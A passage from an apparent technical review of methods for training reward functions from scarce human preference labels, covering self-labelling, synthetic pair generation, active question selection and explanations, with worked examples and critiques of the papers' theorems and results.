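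The second half of the method, temporal cropping, turns each labelled pair into many. Each clip is 60 time steps long. The program picks a random length between 45 and 55 steps and cuts a stretch of that length from each clip, choosing the two starting points separately at random. The label stays the same, on the assumption that someone who prefers one clip to another would still prefer it if the recording had started a moment later. Both stretches must be equally long because the model adds up reward over time, so a longer one would collect more. One pair yields 1,441 different crops, though they overlap heavily.

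Park and colleagues compared SURF with PEBBLE, an established method in which the robot explores on its own before any labels are collected. In a task where an arm opens a window, a robot trained using SURF with 400 labels did as well as one trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500 labels to do the same. For a simulated walker, they varied the number of labels from 50 to 400, and SURF's advantage was largest at 50 and 100. Self-labelling and cropping each helped on its own. Lowering the confidence threshold to 0.95 made the results worse, and raising the share of unlabelled pairs made them slightly worse. SURF still needed 10,000 labels for the task of hammering a nail.

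Cropping is one of several techniques that alter an example slightly and require the model to give the same answer. Kang, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *STRAPPER* that this can go wrong with preferences. In their example, people prefer a car that drives smoothly to one that weaves about but stops for pedestrians. If a single moment is changed so that the smooth driver fails to stop for a pedestrian, people prefer the other car, even though the recording has barely changed. Kang and colleagues call this the similarity trap. The same objection applies to temporal cropping, which can cut the decisive moment out of a clip and keep the label that depended on it.

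In *STRAPPER*'s experiments, methods that train a model to give the same answer for slightly altered clips did well on walking tasks, with 100 and 1,000 labels. They did poorly when an arm had to open a window or press a button, with 400 and 2,000 labels, where precise movements matter more. *STRAPPER* adds a second term to the loss, which compares the model's prediction for one pair with the label of another pair drawn at random and penalises agreement. Because the second label is unrelated to the first pair, the model can do better only by basing its predictions on what distinguishes the pairs. The term also pushes predictions towards certainty. With it, *STRAPPER* matched or beat *SURF* on four manipulation tasks, but performance on the walking tasks fell. The better choice therefore depends on whether small differences matter in the task, which someone with few labels may not know in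 advance.

*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) learned without running the robot. It started with a fixed record of past movements and 100 labelled pairs. It fitted a model to the record to predict what happens after each action, used that model to generate new movements, and had three reward functions label pairs of these. It kept a pair if the functions' average confidence was above 85% or 95%, depending on the task, and they roughly agreed. In the table, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is that of an expert. CQL and IQL are two standard algorithms for training a policy from a fixed record.

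| Tasks and algorithm | 100 labels | 100 labels plus self-labelled pairs | 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, CQL | 59.4 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
| Walking and running, IQL | 65.2 | 66.4 | 77.9 |
| Robot hand, CQL | 59.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| Robot hand, IQL | 67.1 | 71.3 | 70.1 |

The walking and running labels came from people, which makes these rows more valuable than most results in robot control. In the first row, self-labelling seems to replace 1,900 human labels, but about 3.5 of the 5 points come from one of the six datasets, where scores varied by 18 points (one standard deviation) over three runs. In the second row, self-labelling closed less than a tenth of the gap. It did worst on two datasets made partly from expert behaviour. On one, 2,000 labels gave a score of 94, while 100 labels gave 56 with or without synthetic pairs. Liu and colleagues blame the narrow range of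 the recorded behaviour, which also limited what the prediction model could generate.

Cutting the labels from 100 to 20 lowered the averages by only 0.8 points for walking and running with CQL and 2.7 for the hand with IQL. The researchers explain that the rewards in these tasks are simple enough to learn from very few comparisons. That makes the tasks a weak test of what self-labelling can do when 20 or 100 labels are too few.

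### Whether the confidence deserves trust

Liu and colleagues also derive a bound on the loss that a self-trained reward function will have on new pairs. Leaving out a term for the flexibility of the model, it is

expected loss ≤ training loss + ηΩ + 3 · √( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

where η is the share of pseudo-labels that are wrong, Ω the largest loss a single pair can cause, and n the number of labelled and synthetic pairs together. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Adding synthetic pairs shrinks the last term but does nothing to ηΩ. If 13% of the labels are wrong and a wrong one can cost 3, which corresponds to a confidence of 95%, then ηΩ is 0.39. A function that treats every pair as a toss-up has a loss of only 0.69.

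This approach therefore depends on whether the filter removes wrong labels. On three robot-hand tasks, the labels were right 87.4% of the time with the full filter and 85.4% without any. (The paper's text reports gains of 4.5, 2.8 and 6.9%, but its table shows 0.5, 3.4 and 1.9 percentage points.) The confidence threshold for these tasks was 95%. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 87.4% refers to the pairs that passed the filter. If it does, the teacher was badly overconfident. The filter still mattered. In two running and hopping tasks, reward functions trained on unfiltered pseudo-labels did worse than those trained on the 100 human labels alone.

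A reward function trained on a small dataset is likely to be overconfident, because training keeps widening its margins even after it orders every pair correctly. A confidence threshold of 0.99 won't filter out wrong labels if the function assigns at least 99% confidence to nearly every pair. Early stopping helps, but the confidence then depends partly on when training stops.

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 tries to fix this. *PerSPL* (2026), which fits a reward function to each person's preferences, adjusts its confidences on labelled pairs only, so that the model's own pseudo-labels cannot count as evidence that it is right. It also starts each round from a newly randomised model. Checking confidence takes labels too. If the model agrees with 18 out of 20 labelled pairs, its estimated accuracy is 90%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. *ConsistRM* (2026) instead compares each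 new judgement with the average of the model's earlier judgements on the same pair, and withholds the label if they conflict. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) combines a confidence threshold with a test of whether the judgement stays the same when the input is changed in ways that preserve its meaning. Both consistency checks detect unstable judgements, but a model that is consistently wrong will pass them.

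*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the single score that a judge model gives a response with a range, using labelled data to calibrate how wide the range must be. It then compared responses by their ranges, so that uncertain scores had less influence on training. This method had the best average results of the self-labelling methods compared in the paper. It trained a policy directly on the ranges, so the result is only indirect evidence about self-labelled reward functions.

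*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) also trains a policy, using 1% of UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with rated responses, and a large pool of single responses with no comparisons. The method scores each single response by how likely the policy is to write it, per word or part of a word, and labels it good or bad by comparing that score with a threshold. A model with 7 billion parameters trained this way on roughly 600 labelled pairs consistently did better than strong competing methods that used ten times as many pairs. However, UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4, so the scarce labels were also synthetic and probably more uniform than human ones.

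The theorem behind the threshold guarantees, with 95% probability, a threshold that separates all winning responses from all losing ones, but only under a demanding condition. For 600 pairs with equal spread on both sides, the average winner must score about nine standard deviations above the average loser. Real scores overlap far more than that, and comparing responses to the same prompt does not set a common zero across prompts. In practice, the method estimates the threshold with the fewest errors, and the evidence for it comes from the experiment.

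Discarding the pairs a model is unsure about makes sense only when that model also supplies the labels. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) builds synthetic pairs whose intended label is fixed in advance, and it filters them the opposite way. It drops a pair if an existing reward function already gives the intended winner more than an 80% chance, and keeps the pairs on which that function is unsure or wrong. These pairs can correct a reward function's mistakes, but a self-labelling teacher either discards them or labels them wrongly.

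## The case for generating new pairs around the labelled ones

No teacher has to judge a synthetic pair if its label is fixed before the pair is generated. The simplest way to fix the label is to reuse one that a person has already given. A labeller who prefers the beach summary that mentions the cycling would almost certainly still prefer it with one word changed, so her label could cover dozens of variants. Temporal cropping reuses labels in the same way for robot clips. For language models, Tao and colleagues keep the text unchanged and vary the numbers that represent it inside the model.

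### From one labelled pair to many

The method, LENS, uses a variational autoencoder. An autoencoder has two neural networks. The encoder compresses a long list of numbers into a short one, called the latent code, and the decoder approximately rebuilds the original from the code. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each entry of the code, and the decoder receives a random draw from these distributions. A penalty keeps the distributions close to a standard normal distribution. Neighbouring codes then decode to similar outputs, so a slightly altered code should still decode to something like a real example.

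LENS has five steps.

1. Run the language model Llama-3.1-8B on each prompt together with each of its responses, and keep the 4,096 numbers in the last layer. This list is the response's embedding.
2. Train the autoencoder to compress each embedding to 16 numbers and rebuild it. Preferred and rejected responses share most of the encoder, but each group has its own final layer, and an extra term in the loss pushes the two groups' codes apart.
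3. Add random noise with a variance of 0.01 to each entry of a code, many times over, and keep the results that are most probable under the encoder's distribution.
4. Decode these into new embeddings, which correspond to no written text.
5. Pair preferred embeddings with rejected ones, original or synthetic, and fit a small neural network to all the pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

The formula for step 5 combines every preferred embedding in the dataset with every rejected one, even if the two answer different prompts, and the paper doesn't discuss this. Taken literally, the formula would turn 1,000 labelled pairs into a million before any synthesis, but the paper describes its augmented datasets as two, four or eight times the original size. The method must therefore include some further selection that the formula omits.

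This matters because no person ever judged a summary of one post against a summary of another. Suppose both summaries of the first post are good and both summaries of the second are bad. Cross-pairing then includes a pair in which the better of the bad summaries beats the worse of the good ones. For a linear reward function, one can work out what such pairs teach. Let m₁ and m₂ be the midpoints between the two responses' features at each prompt, and z₁ and z₂ the difference vectors. The two cross-prompt pairs have the difference vectors

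(z₁ + z₂)/2 + (m₁ − m₂) and (z₁ + z₂)/2 − (m₁ − m₂)

The midpoints enter with opposite signs, so for a given value of θ · (z₁ + z₂) the combined loss is lowest when θ · (m₁ − m₂) = 0. The pairs therefore push the reward function to give both prompts the same average score. This is harmless if the prompts differ only in their zero point. But if longer posts get longer summaries, it also pushes the weight on length towards zero, regardless of the labellers' preferences about length.

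### What the two theorems establish

The first theorem covers only variants of the same labelled pair. Let r* be the best reward function that the small network could represent, e⁺ and e⁻ the original embeddings, and ê⁺ and ê⁻ their variants. In the simplest case, with high probability,

r*(ê⁺) − r*(ê⁻) ≥ r*(e⁺) − r*(e⁻) − 2L(Gt + ε)

Here t is the maximum length of the added noise, and ε is the largest reconstruction error. G is the most the decoder can magnify a change in the code, and L is the most the reward can change per unit of distance between embeddings. In words, a variant pair keeps the original order if the original margin was large enough to absorb the noise and the reconstruction error.

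With 16 latent numbers and a noise variance of 0.01, t is about 0.64 at 95% confidence. With 1,000 labelled pairs, the average squared reconstruction error was 0.83, which corresponds to a typical distance of about 0.9. L and G are not reported. If both were 1, the right-hand side could fall by about 3.1, which is more than the average original margin of 2.86, so the theorem would guarantee nothing for a typical pair.

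Tao and colleagues checked this directly by scoring the pairs with a reward model fitted to 100,000 human-labelled pairs. The average margin fell only from 2.86 in the original pairs to 2.64 in the variants, and 93.9% of the variants kept the same order. Small perturbations therefore preserve most labels, including incorrect ones.

The second theorem concerns the estimation error, which is how much worse the fitted reward function does on new pairs than the best one available. Suppose synthesis multiplies the dataset by k, and the reconstruction error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᵖ as the number n of labelled pairs grows. The proof compares two upper limits on the estimation error:

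without synthesis: A/√n
with synthesis: A/√(kn) + ((k − 1)/k) · B/nᵖ

The first term falls as k grows. The second is the bias that comes from training on imperfect copies. With very large k only the bias remains, so synthesis lowers the limit if

n^(1/2 − p) < A/B

If p is above 1/2, this condition holds once n is large enough. If p is below 1/2, the left-hand side grows with n, so the condition holds only while n is small. Tao and colleagues estimate p at 0.26, A at about 15.4 and B at 5.63, which puts the threshold at 66 pairs. With these values, synthesis improves the limit only below 66 pairs. They conclude that it helps above 66, which reverses the inequality. At 1,000 pairs and k = 4, the limit nearly doubles, from 0.49 to 0.94.

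Correcting the sign doesn't show that LENS fails at 1,000 pairs, because the error can be lower even when its upper bound is higher. A more basic problem is that the term A/√(kn) treats all kn pairs as independent, although the k versions of a pair depend on one human label. If the labeller misclicked, all k versions are wrong. Repeating a label doesn't reduce the uncertainty about what people prefer. The bias term in the proof also vanishes as n grows, even though the added noise stays the same size. The case for LENS therefore has to rest on its experiments.

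### Results with 1,000 labelled pairs

Tao and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogues (HH-RLHF) and 1,000 from the Reddit summaries (TL;DR). The table shows the average score that the judge, also a reward model, gave to the response each reward function chose from 16 candidates. The scores have no natural unit, so only comparisons within a column pair are meaningful.

| How the new pairs were made | Dialogues: labelled pairs only | Dialogues: 8 times the data | Summaries: labelled pairs only | Summaries: 8 times the data |
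|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 1.43 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.48 |
| New text, whole language model retrained | 1.49 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| New text, small network on frozen embeddings | 1.43 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| New text, labelled by a language model acting as judge | 1.49 | 1.77 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Noise added directly to the embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings drawn from one normal distribution | 1.43 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

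LENS came first on both datasets, and the spread over three runs was small compared with its lead. It beat the methods in the second and third rows even though the teacher that picked their best and worst new texts had learned from more than 100,000 human-labelled pairs, a hundred times as many as LENS had.

A further test used a different judge, GPT-4. Two reward functions, one trained with LENS and one with synthetic text, each selected the best of 16 answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. The researchers then trained a language model on each set of selected answers, and GPT-4 preferred the LENS-based model in 61% of comparisons. LENS's advantage over synthetic text also held for six language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

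Generating the new pairs took 0.2 hours instead of 3.6, which is the claimed 18-fold speed-up. The whole process, including training, took 0.4 hours instead of 5.2, a 13-fold speed-up. The paper also describes the generator as 16,000 times smaller, with 0.5 million parameters against 8 billion. This comparison leaves out the 8-billion-parameter model that still has to process every labelled response, and later every response to be scored.

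With only 100 labelled pairs, quadrupling the data with LENS raised the score on the dialogues from 0.68 to 0.93. LENS still improved the score at every size tested, up to 50,000. But 1,000 labelled pairs without any synthesis gave a score of 1.43, so quadrupling the 100 pairs produced only a third of the gain from labelling 900 more.

### Near-copies in two dimensions

Some of that shortfall is to be expected, because a variant close to a labelled pair compares nearly the same things. Take a linear reward function with two features, the number of details a summary keeps and the number of false statements in it. Suppose the true weights are 1 and −2, so that one false statement cancels out two details. There are three labelled pairs. The preferred summaries keep one, two and three more details than the others, and within each pair both summaries contain the same number of false statements.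 The difference vectors are

(1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0)

All three lie along the first axis. The labels support a positive first weight, but any second weight fits them equally well.

Adding small random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to both features of every summary while keeping the labels might turn the first pair into (1.08, 0.12) or (0.95, −0.15). Along the first axis, the copies fill in the gaps between the labelled pairs. This helps because a flexible reward function that might otherwise fluctuate between differences of one and two details now has to rise more smoothly.

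Along the second axis, the preferred summary has slightly more false statements than the other summary in half of the copies and slightly fewer in the other half. Every copy keeps the label of the original pair, whose summaries did not differ on this axis. If the first weight is held at 1, the average loss is therefore lowest when the second weight is zero, so the copies act much like a penalty on that weight.

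The copies also make this estimate of zero look well supported. With 1,000 copies of each pair, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.4 for the second weight. This puts the true value of −2 five standard errors away, although no labeller compared summaries that differ in false statements. The learned reward gives a summary with one extra detail and one extra false statement one point more than the original, when it should give one point less. More copies would only shrink the standard error further. A single human label on two summaries that differ in false statements would be the first real evidence about the second weight.

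### What the embedding can add

Defenders of LENS can answer that its decoder has learned how real responses vary, so it doesn't scatter points evenly in all directions. Suppose careful writers keep more details and also make fewer false statements, so that most summaries lie near a single line in the two features. An autoencoder could learn that line and generate variants along it. Learning the reward function then only requires finding out which end of the line is better, and a few labels can show that. The decoder lowers the effective dimension, in the sense used for regularisation, because it produces every output from 16 numbers instead of 4,096.

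The experiments partly support this reply. Adding noise directly to the embeddings barely helped, as the two-dimensional example would suggest, while adding it to the latent code helped a great deal. The amount of noise also mattered. On the dialogues, the score without synthesis was 1.43. With four times the data, it was 1.63 at a noise variance of 0.001, 1.96 at 0.01 and 1.51 at 1.0. If LENS provided only near-copies, the smallest noise should have done about as well as the middle setting.

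Another ablation weakens the reply. When preferred and rejected responses shared the whole autoencoder, including the encoder's final layer, the score was only 1.47, hardly better than without synthesis. With two separate autoencoders, it was 1.35. The large gain appeared only when the two groups shared the rest of the network but had separate final encoder layers. Knowing how responses vary in general was therefore not enough. Plausibly, the separate layers move each variant towards what is typical of preferred or rejected responses, which strengthens whatever distinguishes the two groups on average. That would reduce random error, but it relies on the same 1,000 labels.

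Tao and colleagues did not fit a reward function to the 16-number codes alone, without noise or extra pairs. That test would show how much of the gain comes from compression. They also did not test a quality on which the labelled pairs never differed. The line in the example is reliable only to the extent that the habit behind it is. A policy trained on the reward can learn to add details and false statements together, much as the simulated reaching arm left the range of its training runs.

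### Sampling reasons for the same label

A labelled pair can also be expanded without changing either response. *GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) uses 3,000 labelled pairs and a language model that it first trains to write out its reasoning. For each pair, the model produces several judgements under different prompts and random settings, without seeing the human label. Judgements that match the label count as right, and the rest as wrong. If two of five are right, pairing each of them with each of the three wrong ones gives six training pairs from one human label.

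Each pair contains two arguments about the same two responses to one prompt. Training weights each pair by the model's confidence in its own wording, with the most weight on pairs that contrast a confident correct judgement with a confident wrong one.

The result is a judge that compares two responses, rather than a reward function that scores a single response. In the table, accuracy is the share of pairs on which each model agreed with the existing label.

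| Model | RewardBench (mixed tasks) | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B before training | 65.0% | 62.9% | 66.4% | 51.0% |
| Ordinary reward function, 3,000 pairs | 61.2% | 46.7% | 44.2% | 68.0% |
| GFRIEND, 3,000 pairs | 80.4% | 72.4% | 72.1% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 72.2% | 69.6% | 81.0% |

The ordinary reward function scored below chance on two of the tests. Scarce data alone would normally leave it near 50%, so something else was probably wrong with that baseline, and GFRIEND's lead over it means little. GFRIEND's gain over the untrained model, 6 to 15 points on the three general tests, is a fairer measure. For the medical questions, Zhao and colleagues trained on a separate set of 3,000 pairs.

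Their ablation is hard to interpret. The full method reached 83.9%, but only 66.2% without the confidence weights and 67.9% without the sampled reasoning, both below the 68.5% of the ordinary reward function. A gain of nearly 18 points from reweighting the same pairs is surprising. The sampled arguments, however many there are, also concern only differences between responses that someone has already compared. Reasoning can add what the model learned elsewhere about false statements, for example, but it can't show how much this project's labellers mind them.

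### Writing a difference on purpose

Covering a new direction requires responses that differ along it. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) produces such differences deliberately. A language model writes one response to a prompt. The procedure then sets the label, "more preferred" or "less preferred", and asks the model for a second response that is better or worse than the first along named qualities such as relevance, coverage or accuracy. In one example, the model worsens the coverage and accuracy of a Reddit summary. Optionally, a language model then checks the finished pairs and drops the poor ones.

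In the two-dimensional example, instructing the model to insert a false statement into a summary would give a difference vector near (0, −1), which no number of near-copies could produce. The unaltered summary would be marked as preferred. But labelling the pair this way, without a person seeing it, assumes that the designer chose the right qualities and that the model followed the instruction.

Shen and colleagues describe this as a trade. A teacher that labels two ordinary responses makes mistakes, especially when it has to weigh several qualities at once. A response written to order should have a more reliable label, but it may differ from what the policy would normally write. They measure the difference by the ratio

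P(y₂ | x, y₁, label, instruction) / P(y₂ | x)

where y₁ and y₂ are the two responses. A ratio near 1 means that the instruction hardly changed how likely the second response was. The ratios for their pairs were closer to 1 than those of RLCD, an earlier method that writes both responses from contrasting instructions. They were also more spread out, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign of diversity. A wide spread could equally mean that some kinds of response are far too common in the data and others far too rare.

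The experiments used between about 15,000 and 93,000 existing pairs, so they don't test the method under scarcity. They do show whether deliberate differences add anything to ordinary data. These are the accuracies of one small reward model, Gemini-Nano-1, on held-out pairs:

| Training data | Question answering | UltraFeedback | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing pairs only | 63.7% | 79.7% | 74.6% |
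| RMBoost pairs only | 61.3% | 74.6% | 71.5% |
| Both | 68.0% | 90.2% | 77.3% |
| Both, but without named qualities | 63.7% | 88.3% | 75.8% |

Synthetic pairs alone did worse than the existing pairs on all three datasets, but combining the two did better than using either alone. When the instruction was only to write a good or bad response, without the named qualities, the gain in question answering disappeared, while the other two datasets kept most or part of theirs. Skipping the final quality check lowered results by at most about a point, so the named qualities mattered more.

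RMBoost's lead over other synthetic methods was often small. On the Reddit summaries, RLCD reached 76.6% with the same reward model. RMBoost also needed about 30% more tokens (words or parts of words) than RLCD. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that whoever writes the instructions must know all the relevant criteria in advance. If the writer doesn't list false statements as a criterion, the model isn't told to vary them, and the second weight in the example may stay as uncertain as before.

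## The case for spending human labels more carefully

People who favour spending the budget on human labels over synthetic data argue that a project can learn what its own labellers want only by asking them. They say that anything a model adds either repeats the labellers' answers or is a guess based on other people's preferences. Such guesses can be good, as the labels from PaLM 2 showed. But a project that can afford only a few hundred human labels still has to decide which pairs to show people, what to ask about them, and whether to also use the answers to judge how much to trust cheaper labels.

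### Which pair to ask about

Choosing pairs at random wastes labels on questions whose answers the reward function can already predict. Active learning instead picks each question in the light of the earlier answers. Fisher information is highest for close calls, but a close call teaches nothing if every reward function that fits the earlier answers already treats it as one. Zhou and Biyik therefore measured the expected information gain of a question:

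gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Each prediction is the probability that one plausible reward function gives to the first clip winning. H is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0.29 bits at 95%. Here are three pairs with the same average prediction:

| Predictions of the plausible reward functions | Average prediction | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
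| All 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Half 51%, half 49% | 50% | 0.0003 bits |
| Half 95%, half 5% | 50% | 0.71 bits |

Picking the pair with the most uncertain average prediction can't distinguish between the three pairs. Picking by disagreement, measured by how evenly the candidate functions split over the likely winner, rejects the first pair but ranks the other two equally. Only information gain favours the third pair, where a single answer would rule out about half of the candidate functions.

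Computing the gain requires a set of plausible reward functions. Researchers usually train about five networks from different random starts, which is slow because every network needs more training after each answer. The alternative is a probability distribution over the weights of one network. But a table of how each weight varies with every other would have nearly 17 million entries for the 4,096 weights between the two hidden layers alone.

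Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, tracks uncertainty in only 200 directions. It saves 200 snapshots of the network's weights while training on eight labelled pairs, and the differences between snapshots define the directions. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool in robotics for estimating a hidden state from noisy readings, maintains a normal distribution over positions in this smaller space. After each answer, the filter moves the centre of the distribution in proportion to the gap between the answer and the predicted probability, and narrows the distribution in the direction that the question tested. To choose the next question, the program draws 100 reward functions from the distribution and searches a pool of 150,000 pairs for the one with the highest gain.

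### What sixty chosen questions gained

The main experiment covered 12 simulated tasks: running, hopping and walking, twirling a pen with a robot hand, and navigating a maze. A program answered the 60 questions and got 5 to 15% of them wrong. The table shows the improvement from choosing questions by information gain instead of at random, measured by the average log-likelihood of the labels on unseen pairs over the course of the questions (higher is better). The p-value is the probability of a gain at least that large if choosing questions this way made no difference.

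| How the method represents uncertainty | Gain from choosing | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Five separate networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| One network with random parts switched off (dropout) | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Normal approximation around one trained network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

Active choice of questions clearly helped three of the five methods, but not PreferenceEKF, for which Zhou and Biyik concluded that it did about as well as random choice. When both used active choice, PreferenceEKF beat the five networks by 0.05. PreferenceEKF with random questions was therefore still about 0.04 ahead of the five networks with actively chosen ones. In this experiment, how the method learned from the answers mattered more than which questions were asked. PreferenceEKF was also about five times as fast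 as training five networks.

The selection rule can also make results worse. When Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with disagreement, active PreferenceEKF did far worse than random choice on a pen task and a large maze task. Two weaknesses of the disagreement rule may have contributed. It can't distinguish meaningful disagreements between reward functions from trivial ones, and it favours pairs on which the current functions disagree, whether or not these resemble the test pairs.

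The results were least encouraging with crowd-sourced labels from real people. On the same 12 tasks, none of the five methods did better with active choice than with random choice, and none predicted the labels well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the labellers. Their filter assumes one set of preferences with a single peak of probability, so when two people disagree it moves towards a compromise that may suit neither. They designed the method for a single labeller, and the experiment doesn't show how well it would work with one real person.

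PreferenceEKF was also sensitive to three settings that control how strongly each answer moves the distribution, which makes it harder to use in practice. If the updates are too strong, the predictions improve for a few questions and then get steadily worse. A team with only 60 labels may not notice the decline. Robots trained on the rewards from all five methods also performed about equally well, so better predictions didn't lead to better behaviour.

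### Choosing pairs for the later policy

Information gain treats all uncertainty about the reward function alike, even where it would make no difference to the policy. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, start from the policy instead and ask which responses people should compare if the aim is to improve it. Their setting is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to the preference pairs without a separate reward function. The policy defines its own reward,

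r(x, y) = β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where π is again the current policy, π₀ the starting one and β the strength of the penalty. A response scores highly if training has made it more likely.

Developers usually sample both responses in a pair from π. Feng and colleagues add two variants of it:

π⁺(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(r(x, y))
π⁻(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(−r(x, y))

The first variant moves further in the direction that training has taken, and the second moves back towards the starting policy. The theoretical version of the method draws one response from each variant for at least half of the pairs, and draws both from π for the rest. At the start of training the reward is zero everywhere, so all three policies are the same and the method reduces to ordinary sampling.

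The reason for this mixture lies in the shape of the logistic function. During fitting, a pair corrects the reward function in proportion to the error in its predicted probability. For small errors this is roughly

p(1 − p) × (true margin − predicted margin)

where p is the predicted probability. The policy, however, depends on the error in the margin itself. At a predicted margin of 3, p(1 − p) is 0.045 instead of the 0.25 at a margin of zero, so ordinary fitting gives the same error about 5.5 times less influence. The new sampling rule, together with a weight for each prompt in the loss, makes pairs count in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)), and the two factors cancel. Feng and colleagues prove that each step of fitting then also moves the policy in the direction that raises its true reward fastest, after the penalty for leaving π₀, apart from a second-order error.

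The method spends extra labels on pairs for which the current reward predicts a clear winner, because a mistake there can mislead the policy and ordinary fitting would barely correct it. The usual advice is to ask about close calls instead. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. It also drops terms that are small only when the predicted margins are already close to the true ones, which is less likely when labels are few.

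Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with a simplified version of the method, collecting new pairs during training. They report higher rewards than with other sampling methods, and they saved over 40% in labels and computing when they collected pairs after each pass through the data. An existing reward model, Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, replaced the human labellers and also measured the final reward. It always gives the same response the same score, unlike the crowd whose labels made active choice fail in robot control, so the saving with human labellers could be smaller.

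### Asking for the reason

Even when the pairs are chosen well, each answer gives at most one bit of information. The preferred beach summary was longer and kept more details, and the labeller could have said in a few words which of these she cared about. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method that uses such explanations, and tests it on simulated robots.

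A language model that stays frozen turns the task description into a vector u and the reason into a vector s. A trainable network turns each clip into a vector φ, and the clip's reward is φ · u. The method then splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

φ = φ₁ + φ₂, with φ₁ = (φ · s / ‖s‖²) s

This also splits the reward into φ₁ · u and φ₂ · u. Training applies the usual Bradley-Terry loss to φ₁ · u alone, so that the stated reason has to account for the preference. A second term penalises any difference in φ₂ · u between the two clips. A third limits φ₁ · u's share of the reward, so that φ₂ · u doesn't vanish. With these terms, the network learns to represent an object's size along the vector for "the cube is larger" and to keep its colour from affecting the comparison.

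In the main test, a robot arm has to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube is always red in the training pairs for picking up a cube and always blue in those for placing one in a bin, so a reward function for either task can fit every label by colour alone. Hwang and colleagues used 1,000 pairs per task and then swapped the colours. The table shows how often the fitted reward still favoured the clip with the larger cube.

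| Training | Picking, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Both tasks, no reasons | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Both tasks, reasons on 25% of pairs | 78.3% | 94.0% |
| Both tasks, reasons on 50% of pairs | 76.7% | 94.7% |
| Both tasks, reasons on all pairs | 82.0% | 94.0% |

Hwang and colleagues compare the 78.3% with the 54.0% in the first row. The second row is a fairer baseline, because training on two tasks with opposite colours already makes colour a less reliable clue. Against that baseline, adding reasons to a quarter of the pairs still gained 18 points in picking and 12 in placing.

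Reasons also reduced the number of labels needed. In picking, 200 pairs per task with reasons gave 73.3%, while 2,000 without them gave 69.3%. In placing, 200 pairs with reasons did nearly as well as 2,000 without, at 74.7% against 76.7%. Extra pairs without reasons repeat the same link between size and colour, so they can't separate the two. When the reward function took camera images as input instead of a list of sizes, colours and positions, the one-task version ranked the right clip higher in only 17% of picking comparisons after the swap, because it had learned to follow colour. In a separate two-task test with images, picking and pushing, reasons raised this to 71%.

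The difference between 25% and 100% was small because every pair in this test carried the same sentence, "the cube is larger", so each repetition gave the network little new information. A designer who knew that only size mattered could have written the sentence once. A second test, closer to ordinary labelling, used 15 different reasons across several tasks in which a robot moves a puck. On a task without any training pairs, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 66.3%, though the margin of error is wide because the test set had only 100 pairs for that task.

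A program supplied all the preferences and reasons. In the puck tasks, it picked a reason at random, favouring the parts of the true reward in which the preferred clip was furthest ahead. People can be wrong about why they prefer something, or mention only what is easiest to put into words. The stricter version of ReCouPLe, which produced the figures above, assumes that the stated reason is the only one. If a labeller writes "it keeps more details" about a summary that is also more accurate, the second loss term pushes the reward function to treat the difference in accuracy as irrelevant. A looser version only requires the stated reason to count for more than the rest. It better preserves reasons the labeller left out, but it reached only 63.3% in the picking task with swapped colours.

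### Letting trusted labels weight the others

Projects with few careful labels often have access to many doubtful ones, from anonymous users, other projects or a teacher model. The simplest way to combine them is to train on the doubtful pairs first and the trusted ones afterwards. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, instead use the trusted pairs to decide how much each doubtful pair should count. Pair i gets a weight wᵢ of zero or more, and training minimises

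w₁ × (loss on pair 1) + … + wₙ × (loss on pair n)

The aim is to find the weights that give the trained reward function the lowest loss on the trusted pairs. Trying every possible combination of weights would take far too many training runs, so the method calculates how a slight change in each weight would have changed the final loss on those pairs. This derivative is called a metagradient.

For a linear reward function and a single training step, the calculation is short. Raising the weight of pair i lowers the loss on trusted pair j in proportion to

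(1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ) × (zᵢ · zⱼ)

where z is a pair's difference vector and p the probability that the function currently gives to the marked winner. Return to the summaries with two features, details and false statements, and suppose a trusted labeller prefers the one with fewer false statements, which gives the difference vector (0, −1). A doubtful pair with the vector (1, −1) points partly the same way, so its weight rises. One with (1, 1), whose winner contains more false statements, loses weight. One with (1, 0) keeps its weight, because the trusted pair has no bearing on it.

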